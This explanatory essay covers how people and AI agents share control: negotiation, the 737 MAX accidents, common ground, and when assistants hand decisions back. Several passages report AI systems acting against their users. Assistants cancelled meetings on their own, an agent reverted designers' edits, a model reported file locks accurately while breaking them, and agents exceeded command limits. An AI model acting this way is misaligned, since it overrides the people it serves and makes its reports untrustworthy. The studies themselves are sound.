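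People seem to learn even more than this from each other's force. In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (2017), Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues had pairs of people follow a moving target while a virtual elastic band joined their hands. In the model that best explained their movements, each person used the band's pull to work out where the partner was aiming, and improved their own aim accordingly. A robot programmed with the same model helped people about as much as a human partner did. Both partners were following the same target, so each had good reason to use the other's estimate, but the driver and the software have different targets.

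Force can show that two parties disagree, and in which direction, but not why. A driver may grip the wheel hard because she has seen a pothole or because a wasp has flown into the car.

### When neither side gives way

*From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) measures the conflict between two commands by how far they point in opposite directions and how much they differ in strength. In the paper's simulation, a person and the automation steer the same object towards goals that are 0.6 units apart. If neither changes its goal, the object comes to rest between the two goals while both keep pushing. With the simulation's settings, the stiffness formula puts the object about 0.25 units from the person's goal.

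In a second version, the automation gradually moves its goal towards the person's, faster when the measured conflict is high. The two goals converge, and the person and the automation gradually stop pushing against each other. However, the software is given the person's goal from the start, which a real system often would not be. Varga and colleagues also define the conflict score so that it never falls below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the automation moves towards the person's goal even when there is no conflict. The simulation therefore shows that yielding ends a standoff, but not that measuring the conflict was necessary.

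### Offers and concessions

If the automation always yields, the pair can't use information that only the automation has. Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, point out that a car connected to other cars may have information about traffic far beyond what its driver can see. They therefore treat the driver and the automation as equals, with neither able to overrule the other. In their example, the car is approaching a junction. The driver can propose left, straight on or right on a touch pad, and the automation makes its own proposals. The automation gives most weight to the total journey time, while the driver wants to avoid a delay at this junction.

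Each party rates the options by their utility, or how good they are for it. It also has a target utility, which is the least it will currently settle for. The target falls as time passes:

U_target(ν) = U_max · (1 − ν^(1/ε))

U_max is the utility of the party's favourite option, and ν is the time, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. A party with a high concession rate ε concedes early, while one with a low ε holds out until just before the deadline. At any moment, a party offers the option with the lowest utility that still meets its target. It accepts the other side's offer if it values that offer at least as much as its own.

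Suppose the junction is ten seconds away and the utilities are as follows:

| Option | Utility to the automation | Utility to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Straight on | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If both have a concession rate of 1, their targets fall by 0.1 every second. The automation first offers left, and the driver offers right. After three seconds the automation's target is 0.7, so it offers straight on. The driver's target is also 0.7, but straight on is worth only 0.6 to her, so she keeps offering right. A second later her target reaches 0.6 and they agree to go straight on.

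Now suppose the driver is stubborn, with a concession rate of 0.2. After eight seconds her target is still 0.67 and she still proposes turning right. By then the automation's target has dropped to 0.2, so it also proposes turning right, and they agree. Compared with going straight on, she gains 0.4 and the automation loses 0.5. If the automation has the same concession rate as the driver, they agree to go straight on, but only after 8.3 seconds, when the junction is very close.

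To deal with stubborn drivers, Rothfuß and colleagues have the automation use Bayes' rule to estimate the driver's preferences and concession rate from her offers. It can then change its own concession rate. It might give in immediately if the driver clearly won't concede, or hold out if its preferred route is worth the effort. One negotiation produces only a few offers, so the automation has to build up the estimate over several negotiations.

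There is some evidence that people like being treated as equals in this way. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy* (Rothfus, Worner and colleagues, 2023) compared automation that bargained as an equal with designs in which one side led and the other followed. The equal designs had better joint performance, and people trusted the cooperation more and were more satisfied with it. Equality is easier to accept for a choice of route, where losing delays the driver by a few minutes, than it would be for emergency braking.

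The parties can also negotiate over control itself. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022) applies negotiation to a simulated search-and-rescue robot, where the operator and the software could disagree about which of them should drive. Negotiation lets them resolve the disagreement, but working out the best moment to switch is a separate problem.

### Reading a push as an offer

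A person can make an offer by pushing on a robot instead of using a screen. *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, by Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann, describes software for a robot that walks hospital patients to examination rooms while they lean on its forearm rest. The robot prefers to keep to the right of the corridor, but a patient may want to cut the corner. A sensor in the robot's shoulder measures the force between them, and the robot treats any force above a threshold as an offer. A forward push means "go faster" and a sideways push means "turn".

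A walk down a corridor has no natural deadline, and Schneider and colleagues thought that an artificial one would make the robot behave unintuitively. Their robot instead gives way more when the patient gives way less. It scores each of the last *l* steps from −2, if the force fell although the robot had not moved towards the patient, to +2, if the force rose even though it had. It adds the scores to get a total, *M*. When *M* is positive, the share of its own utility that the robot will sacrifice is, at the standard setting,

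U_L = (M / 2l)²

and when *M* is negative it sacrifices nothing. Over five steps the highest possible total is 10. A total of 5 makes the robot give up a quarter of its utility, and a total of 10 makes it give up everything.

In simulation, a patient who never yielded strayed an average of 10 centimetres from his preferred path, while the robot strayed 35 centimetres from its own. When the patient was very compliant, he strayed 58 centimetres and the robot 8. So the robot led or followed depending on how the patient behaved, without anyone setting a mode.

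This rule rewards stubbornness, which is probably right for a patient who wants to choose where to walk. But a patient might also push because his hip hurts or he is losing his balance. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to find out how reliably the force indicates where a real patient wants to go. Their argument that the patient and the agent will always reach agreement also assumes that both are heading for the same room. If the patient wants to go to the toilet first, he needs some other way to say so.

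Researchers are also trying to describe such behaviour more generally. *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024) adds a single parameter for how firmly a person sticks to a desired path, so the automation can respond to each person differently. *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid* (Schneider, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies negotiation to a robot that helps people stand up.

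### Signalling several steps ahead

A push or a choice of turn reveals only the next move. Two people carrying a sofa might disagree about the next step because only one has noticed that the hallway is blocked. It would help them to know each other's whole planned route.

The shared-control game is a formal model of this problem. Two players take turns controlling one token, and each knows only which moves are possible for itself. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, using the board game Gnomes at Night, in which each player sees a different maze. A wall in one player's maze doesn't block the other, so a player who is stuck can hand over control. Players can also mark a series of squares they would like their partner to move through.

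The agent treats these squares as a request. When planning, it adds a small bonus for each marked square it visits, and the bonus grows towards the end of the route. For example, three squares might be worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1 point. Each step subtracts 1 point, so a bonus can at most cancel out the penalty for one step, and the agent can still take a shortcut or go round a wall that its partner can't see. The agent also estimates where the partner's walls are from the partner's moves. Chen and colleagues relied on moves because an earlier version, which updated the agent's beliefs from conversation, could pick up mistakes.

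Eighteen students each played three games with each of three agents. Students working with the agent that used whole routes reached the goal in 3 more games out of 54 than with the agent that used only the next step, and in 10 more than with the agent that followed the shortest path it could find. They also switched control less often, with medians of 5 and 12 fewer switches respectively. The difference of three games is too small to support a strong conclusion, though students also found the agent that used whole routes less frustrating and less demanding.

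Some participants wanted to communicate things that the markings weren't designed for. When walls shut them in, they marked the squares around the closed area to signal that they were trapped. They were also frustrated when the agent seemed to ignore their route. The agent may have had a good reason, such as a wall, but it couldn't tell them. Chen and colleagues suggest adding natural language or requests for clarification.

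### Propose, evaluate, resolve

In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) separate three stages that most planning models combine. One party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and a rule then determines which action is carried out. The rule depends on how much autonomy the agent has and how much attention the person is paying. Separating the stages lets a designer change how people are expected to respond to proposals without rewriting the model of what happens when the robot moves.

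Their example is a choice between three bridges. Each brings an immediate gain or loss, which depends on who does the crossing, and a chance of a later reward:

| Bridge | If the person crosses | If the robot crosses | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with 80% probability |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with 99% probability |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with 90% probability |

The person counts only 20% of a later reward, while the robot counts 99%. Acting alone, the person picks bridge 1, for a value of 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6, and the robot picks bridge 3, for a value of about 120.

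When the robot gives advice, it suggests an action and the person decides whether to carry it out herself. Suppose it suggests bridge 2. If she accepts, the value is −15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150, or about 132, which is more than either would achieve alone. If she rejects the suggestion, she goes back to bridge 1, which has a value of 16.6. Advice is worth about 126 on average if the chance that she accepts is 95%, but only about 40 if it is 20%. Advice is better than letting the robot cross by itself only if she accepts at least 90% of the time.

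Under authorisation, the robot asks for permission and does the crossing itself if she agrees. If she refuses, she takes control and chooses for herself. Bridge 2 is now worth only 107 even if she approves, because the robot's crossing subtracts 40 instead of 15. The robot would do better to request bridge 3, which is worth 120 with her approval and 16.6 without it. In this example, asking permission can never be worth more than letting the robot act alone. The benefit of asking is that she can veto the robot's choice, which matters if its figures are wrong.

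The comparison mixes two scales, since it values accepted advice using the robot's foresight and rejected advice using the person's. Using the robot's foresight for both would make little difference here, raising bridge 1's value to about 23 and lowering the threshold for advice from 90% to 89%.

The person's attention matters because, in the model, an attentive person looks further ahead. At 20% foresight she values bridge 2 at 14.7, slightly less than bridge 1, but at 22% she would prefer bridge 2. When Shekhar and colleagues simulated the choice on a grid, the best advice at a spot just above the second bridge was to cross if she was attentive and to move away if she wasn't. If she is paying too little attention to respond, the system can switch to a recovery routine. Another paper by Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, adds that an agent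 might delay its action or ask for confirmation as her engagement declines.

Nobody has tested these acceptance rates on real people, and a real agent would have to estimate how attentive someone is. The person can also only answer yes or no. She can't reply "bridge 2, but after the snow melts", and the robot can't explain why bridge 2 is worth the initial loss, which a short-sighted person needs to understand.

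### Force, offers and argument

A person and an agent can explain their reasons through dialogue, but it is slow. Saying "there's a pothole in the middle of the lane" takes about two seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres.

| Method | Speed | What it can express | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Fractions of a second | The direction and strength of a preference | The stiffer party, unless the designer limits its force |
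| Offers | Usually a second or more for each offer | A choice between known options and, over several offers, how firmly someone holds to it | Between equals, nobody, though the slower to concede has an advantage; under advice or authorisation, the person evaluating the proposal |
| Dialogue | Several seconds for each turn | Reasons, conditions and options that nobody had listed | Whoever a separate rule names |

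The methods work best in combination. The driver should be able to override the software to avoid the pothole, and the software could ask about it afterwards if she keeps steering left on the same stretch of road. The workshop paper *Let's Negotiate with Automation* argues that the style of negotiation should depend on what caused the disagreement. The software needs information if it has failed to detect a pothole, but it needs to change its target if the driver just dislikes driving close to the kerb.

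### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, the pilots and a piece of software repeatedly moved the same part of the aircraft in opposite directions.

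The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS lowered it by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the sensor in use was reading about 21 degrees too high.

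The pilots could tilt the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column, which also interrupted MCAS. But if the sensor reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again, and it could lower the nose for more than nine seconds at a time. The Lion Air captain and the software went through this cycle more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo what MCAS had done, and the aircraft dived.

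MCAS did not use the pilots' resistance as evidence that it might be wrong. Each correction only paused it, and it reacted to the twentieth the same way as to the first. A system that recorded opposing inputs, as the hospital robot does, would have detected within the first minute or two that the pilots were extremely unwilling to yield.

Force didn't settle the conflict either. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the automatic system from tilting the stabiliser nose-down. Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot would be pulling back. The column still moved the elevator, but this smaller surface could not make up for a stabiliser tilted far enough the other way. The pilots could feel that the column was heavy, but they couldn't easily identify what they were opposing. They also had several warnings to deal with, and the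 Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and pilot training.

The pilots could have overridden the automation with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. On the next flight, the captain had to recognise the problem before he could use them, and he was busy holding the nose up.

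The Ethiopian crew had been told about the switches in instructions that Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration sent out after the first crash. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the crew used the switches after MCAS had lowered the nose twice. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric control that the pilots needed to tilt the stabiliser back. They tried to move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit, but at that speed the air pressed on it too hard. When the electric system came back on, MCAS lowered the nose again. American and French investigators put more weight than the Ethiopian report on the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at high thrust, which let the speed build up.

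The Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. It compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't tilt the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

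## What must both sides perceive?

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS was responding to a false sensor reading, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. The ideas of joint attention, common ground and shared situation awareness help explain what a person and an agent need to perceive in common.

### A cat in the doorway

Suppose the woman in the wheelchair is heading for the kitchen, and her cat is asleep in the doorway. She sees the cat, and the chair's sensors detect something low on the floor. Both are attending to the same thing, which is the core of joint attention. Psychologists usually also require each party to be aware of the other's attention, as when a toddler points at a dog and looks back to check that her father is looking too.

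People who are together do this almost effortlessly. In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* describes a rule of thumb by which two people who are in the same place and attending to roughly the same thing treat it as something they both know about. The woman can't safely use this rule with the chair because it has no eyes for her to follow and may not have detected the cat.

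Common ground is what both parties know, and know that the other knows. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. In their example, two people at a piano have to agree on which duet to play and then keep adjusting to each other's timing and loudness. Common knowledge, one of Bratman's conditions for a shared intention, is closely related. If a light on the armrest comes on when the chair detects an obstacle, the woman knows that the chair has detected the cat. The chair also needs some sign that she has seen the cat, such as her easing the joystick slightly. Otherwise it may brake for a cat that she is already steering around.

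Two parties can have the same information without having it in common. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that experiments should therefore hold constant what people know and vary only whether they know it in common. Suppose the man with the busy week and his assistant have both read an email in which the client rules out Wednesdays. If he doesn't know the assistant has read it, he has to repeat the point or check every proposal for Wednesdays.

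People establish common ground as they talk, by nodding, asking "which one?" or reading back a phone number. Clark and Krych (2004) describe this as working towards a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues say that everyone in a joint activity shares responsibility for maintaining and repairing common ground. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to establish common ground and seemed to respond as if it already existed.

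The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a team shares situation awareness when its members' perceptions, interpretations and expectations are compatible enough for them to act together.

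The woman sees a shape in the doorway, recognises her cat, and expects it to get up as the chair approaches. The chair detects an object 20 centimetres high, classifies it as an obstacle, and predicts that it will stay still. She pushes forward and the chair brakes. Both have detected the same object, and the light has made it common ground that something is there, but her prediction of what it will do differs from the chair's.

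### Different views of one task

The woman and the chair don't need to perceive the same things. She can't see the floor behind her when she reverses, and the chair can't distinguish a cat from a shopping bag. Each is useful partly because it covers what the other misses. But she needs to know what the chair can't detect. If its sensors miss glass and she relies on it to stop before a glass door, they will hit the door. The chair should also warn her about an object behind her, even if it would give no warning about the same object in front, where she can see it.

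Lindley and colleagues make the same point about a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another gathers data, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. The members may know different things and disagree, but they have to understand these differences well enough to coordinate. The statistician needs to know whether the agent dropped the incomplete records, and that the agent had no way of finding out why they were incomplete, but she doesn't need to read every line of code.

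What someone can perceive also limits what they can control. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) gives the example of a person operating a robot's hand remotely. The operator chooses how the hand explores an object, but with a camera and no sense of touch, she can't feel the object slipping and doesn't know to adjust. Software that reads the force sensors could tighten the grip or warn her, provided its designer knew that she couldn't feel the slip.

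The idea of common ground is harder to apply when much of the work is physical. *Reconsidering Common Ground* ran into difficulties when it tried to use Clark's theory to analyse part of an abdominal operation that a surgical team performed with a camera inside the patient. A theory built around conversation may not transfer easily to a task where people also follow one another's hands and instruments.

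### Showing where the agent is heading

Someone who shares control with a robot arm may want to know what the arm is about to do. In Brooks and Szafir's *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), 27 people used a game controller to make a robot pick up four objects from a table. The software guessed which object they wanted and blended its commands with theirs. Everyone wore an augmented-reality headset, which added images to their view of the room.

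One group saw nothing of the software's plans. Another saw a sphere around the object the software had inferred was the goal. The last group saw the sphere and virtual copies of the robot's gripper along its planned path. Each person tried three levels of assistance, with the software's share of the command set at 25%, 50% or 99%.

| Display | Part of the movement with no input from the person | Predictability (out of 5) | Usability (out of 100) |
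|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path found the robot more predictable and left it alone for more of the movement. Showing only the goal made no significant difference to either measure. One likely reason is that an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before it can reach it, because a joint has hit its limit. The movement then looks like a mistake, even though the sphere marking the goal is on the right object. No group saw the path without the goal, so showing the path alone might have worked as well as showing both.

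People were more willing to let the robot work, but they didn't clearly like the system more, since the differences in usability weren't statistically significant. Brooks and Szafir measured this willingness only during successful grasps, so their figures don't show whether people who could see the path were quicker to take over when the software chose the wrong object, which is when a display would matter most.

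### Who moved the button?

An agent also has to perceive what the person is doing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* with professional designers using Figma, a program for laying out web pages and apps on a shared canvas. Their first agent took spoken requests and worked on the canvas one visible step at a time, such as adding a rectangle or a shadow. A small character marked where it was working.

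Ten designers used it to make one section of a web page and then a whole page. All ten said they felt they were working with the agent instead of handing over a job and reviewing the result. They could anticipate its next steps, and some noticed early that it had misread a request or that their own instructions had been unclear. "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening", one said. Several wanted to join in, because showing the agent a change seemed easier than describing it.

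The agent couldn't support this. The designers could see what it was doing, but when it compared the canvas with its earlier state after each step, it couldn't separate their edits from its own. If a designer moved a button while the agent was working, the agent might treat the new position as an error and move the button back. Designers whose work it had reverted or misinterpreted stopped intervening, and saved their ideas about working together for the interview afterwards.

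Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO. It checks what the designer changed while it was idle, and while working, it attributes each new change to the designer or to itself. It revises its plan only when the designer's actions conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Designers could stop CLEO at any time or give it further instructions while it worked.

Twelve designers, none of whom had less than two years' professional experience, worked with CLEO on two tasks. The next day Son and colleagues showed them recordings of the session and asked why they had acted as they did. The recordings contained 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request. A turn could include several kinds of behaviour:

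| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.2% |
| Left CLEO to it and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave new spoken instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped CLEO | 7.1% |

Designers worked at the same time as CLEO in several ways. Some edited the element CLEO was editing, or changed one item to show what they wanted elsewhere. Others finished a part CLEO hadn't reached yet, copied a piece of its unfinished work into their own design, or duplicated all of that work and developed the copy separately.

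Designers made many of these contributions for reasons other than correcting mistakes. They stepped in after a drop in quality in 15.3% of turns and after a misreading of the task in 10.6%. But in 14.5% they wanted to see or use a result sooner, in 9.8% they were ready to refine details, and in 4.3% the unfinished work gave them a new idea. Son and colleagues expect better agents to need fewer corrections, but people would still have these other reasons to join in.

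The study doesn't isolate the effect of tracking who did what. CLEO also had the stop button and accepted instructions mid-task, different designers used it, and Son and colleagues didn't count turns in the first study. Still, the first agent's reversals gave people an obvious reason not to work on the canvas, and CLEO removed that reason.

An agent can know who made a change without knowing why. If a designer makes one heading blue, she may want every heading blue, or only that one. If she copies a panel and edits the copy, CLEO should probably leave the copy alone and continue with the original. Designers also needed to understand CLEO. Those who didn't yet know how well it could do a task often watched it from start to finish, even when they noticed something they might have changed.

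### Old information

Common ground can also go out of date. Suppose the assistant reads the man's calendar at 9:00, finds Wednesday afternoon free, and reasonably plans to move the budget meeting there. A colleague books the slot at 9:05, and at 9:10 the assistant moves the meeting into it.

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) created this kind of failure on purpose in a customer-service test. A simulated customer controlled a phone, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol controlled the customer's account with the phone company. In some episodes, Heng changed a figure in the account after the agent had read it but before the agent acted. The agent acted on the old figure in all ten of these episodes without checks. It did the same in all ten with ordinary checks, which confirmed that each action was allowed under the account's current state, and in those ten it never reread the figure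 unprompted.

Another version recorded which facts the agent had read and, before each action, checked whether any had changed. With this safeguard, the agent did not act on an old figure in any of ten episodes. The ordinary checks had failed because they tested only whether the action was permitted, which it was, and not whether the agent's reason for it still held.

Heng also tried undoing a change after the agent had made it. With ordinary checks, the agent treated the job as done and scored an average of 0.07 out of 1. When the system sent one notice that the change no longer held, the agent redid the work in all 15 episodes and scored 1.00.

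Because Heng introduced the failures, these results don't show how often they happen in normal use. In two other tasks, the agent did re-read a fact that had changed. The test's grader didn't penalise actions based on old figures, so a company that relied on the scores would never have noticed such actions.

More reasoning can't replace missing information. Heng proves that an agent can always choose a valid action only if, for everything it might observe,

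⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅

where *x* runs over all the situations that would look the same to the agent, and C(x) is the set of actions that are valid in situation *x*. In words, at least one action has to be valid in every situation the agent can't tell apart. If there are *k* such situations and no action is valid in more than one of them, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

The man's calendar shows Friday evening as free whether or not he has promised to be at the concert, so the assistant can't determine whether he has by studying the calendar more closely. It can still ask him, or propose Friday morning, which would not conflict with the concert. Similarly, the wheelchair drives straight down the hall before it has identified which door the woman wants.

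In an experiment on this limit, Heng gave GPT-6 Sol 40 logs of changes to a shared setting and asked which version was current. The model was right every time when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three answers were equally likely, and the model got between 12 and 17 right. Longer reasoning, a second agent to check the answer and a vote among five attempts all failed to beat chance significantly. When Heng added one sentence stating the current version, the model again got all 40 right. In a repeat with 80 new logs, the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5 usually answered as though the hidden event had changed nothing.

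Often the information is available and the agent doesn't look for it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models that could search the web, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. A model asked directly whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive could easily find that he had died in March 2026. But if the request was indirect, such as for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book, a model that didn't check might suggest him.

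When set to reason at length, the models answered at least 96.5% of direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly all set-ups. Their accuracy on indirect requests was typically 27.5 percentage points lower. The gap was 15 points for people who had left public office, perhaps because models treat a change of officeholder as likely. Many failures occurred because the model never searched for the fact that had changed.

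An agent may retrieve the new information and still not use it. *STALE* (2026) tested agents on 400 everyday scenarios in which something they had stored about a user was no longer true, and the best model scored 55.2%. The man could reasonably want to know when the assistant last read his calendar and what it found.

### The limits of showing more

Displaying everything the agent detects, infers and plans would give people a lot to read. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) warn that too much information can overload people and make them worse at urgent tasks. They suggest giving reasons and predictions while people are planning or the task is unfamiliar, and brief cues while people are acting. The designers who used CLEO had similar preferences. Some wanted to follow each operation when the stakes were high, while others wanted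 to see only finished sections.

Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army report, describe displays that show an agent's plan, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts with their likelihood. In three military simulations, this helped people use the agent's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. Each decision in those tests was a frozen moment, though, with no new events arriving while the person read. In a moving car, Barnes and colleagues think, a display that suggests immediate action could prompt the driver to intervene wrongly, or to take over too slowly to prevent an accident. They would rather show traffic and pedestrians further ahead and leave split-second responses to the software. (A driver who has stopped following the road faces a harder version of this problem when the car asks him to take over.)

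Agents don't always benefit from more information either. Lindley and colleagues cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful.

Explanations bring a different risk, because a clear explanation of a decision may not describe what produced it. Lou and colleagues point out that a language model's fluent output can hide how little evidence supports it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a gap between what an agent could report and what it did. A small model, acting without reasoning first, was supposed to respect locks on files. It broke the rule for log files 112 times, and in 106 of those cases the last information it had received correctly showed that the file was locked. When asked about the state of files like these, the model was almost always right, so its answers gave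 no sign that it would ignore the lock.

The man may therefore learn little from asking his assistant whether it knows about the concert. A better test is to ask it to plan the week once with the concert and once without, and see whether the plan for Friday evening changes. The robot's path display avoids part of this problem because it draws the route that the controller will try to follow. A language model's explanation is separate text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the action.

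Accurate, current information may not change what anyone does. In another of Heng's experiments, three software agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) shared a limit of 20 commands. They exceeded it in all five runs, using between 57 and 72. Showing them a live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but they still exceeded the limit in four out of five runs. When the surrounding software refused the twenty-first command, they stayed within the limit every time and made about as much progress on the task. People might do better with the same counter, although many drivers speed despite having a speedometer.

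## When should an agent hand a decision over?

On Monday morning, the assistant asks the man which of Tuesday's two appointments to move. He would choose better than the assistant, but he is on a train with no signal, and the client wants an answer soon. Even if the assistant understands his goals perfectly, it still has to work out who should decide and how long it can wait for him.

Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change, during a task, how much it decides for itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reviews several rules from the 1990s for when an agent should pass a decision to a person. Depending on the rule, the agent does so when it is very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, when it lacks the ability to decide, or when the person's decision has a higher expected value. Under each rule, the agent chooses once,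 either to act or to hand the decision over and wait.

### The assistant that cancelled the wrong meeting

Scerri and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on themselves. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant. The assistant tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, offered the user as a speaker and ordered lunch.

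The first version of the assistant learned from users' earlier answers when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited until the user replied, however long that took. Colleagues sat waiting in meetings because the missing person's assistant still had no answer. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself.

This worked better at first, but it led to dramatic mistakes. When the five minutes ran out, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, and also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule took no account of the other people in the meeting.

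The assistant had asked because it was badly placed to decide, but the time limit returned the decision to it. Waiting indefinitely wasted everyone else's time, and deciding after five minutes risked a serious mistake. A person would probably have told the others that the meeting would start fifteen minutes late, and tried to reach the absent colleague again.

### Planning to ask, wait and take the decision back

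Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of moves that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. H means giving the decision to the human, A means the agent decides, and D means changing the arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. The rule that failed was H(5)A, in which the agent asks, waits five minutes and then decides. Under HDHA, the agent asks, gains time, keeps waiting for the person and then decides.

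To compare strategies, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to reply by a given time, and what waiting costs. If the quality of the decisions doesn't change over time, the expected value of asking and then taking the decision back at time *T* is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · (Q_H − W(t)) dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt) · (Q_A − W(T))

Q_H is the value of the person's decision, Q_A is the value of the agent's, P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and W(t) is the total loss from waiting until then. The first part covers cases where the person replies in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

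Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about asking, that the man's choice between Tuesday's appointments is worth 10 points and the assistant's guess is worth 1. Each hour, if he hasn't already replied, there is an even chance that he will. Waiting loses 1 point in the first hour, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth, because the client grows more impatient. The assistant can also ask the client for another day, which loses 2 points in goodwill and resets the hourly loss to 1.

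| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once (A) | 1 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes (H) | Falls without limit |
| Ask, and decide after three hours (HA) | 5.9 |
| Ask, buy time after two hours, and decide three hours later (HDHA) | 6.5 |

Each extra hour offers a 50% chance of gaining 9 points, worth 4.5 points on average, so the assistant should wait through the third hour, which costs 4, but not the fourth. If every hour cost 2 points, waiting one more hour would always be worthwhile, and the assistant should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that has handed a decision over should not take it back if the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays the same.

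Giving a person more time to reply is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time helps little if the person is about to answer anyway or is unlikely to answer. No single strategy is best in every situation, and longer ones aren't always better.

In Electric Elves, the best strategy depended heavily on where the user was. People took about five minutes to answer a message on their office computer and about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking the user and then deciding scored 41.9 in the model, and adding a postponement raised the score to 42.05. With the user away from the department, the same postponement lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. For a large meeting with the user away, asking first scored no higher than deciding at once.

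The researchers built these calculations into the assistants using a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. They also prevented the assistants from postponing any meeting more than three times. Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the earlier serious mistakes recurred. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes sooner than necessary.

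That is encouraging, but the researchers were among the users and had no comparison group. Users also adapted to the system. Some arrived a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

As the researchers raised the model's penalty for postponing a meeting, the assistant asked its user more often at first and then less often. It could safely postpone without asking when the penalty was low and safely rule out postponing when the penalty was very high, so it needed the user most in between.

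People now run several agents at once, which makes their attention scarcer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many tasks that share one person who is available only some of the time. While an agent waits for a reply, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or search existing records for the answer. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question. The assistant could do the same on Monday by drafting both versions of Tuesday's schedule while it waits and checking whether the client has already written to say which time is better.

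### Keeping someone able in charge

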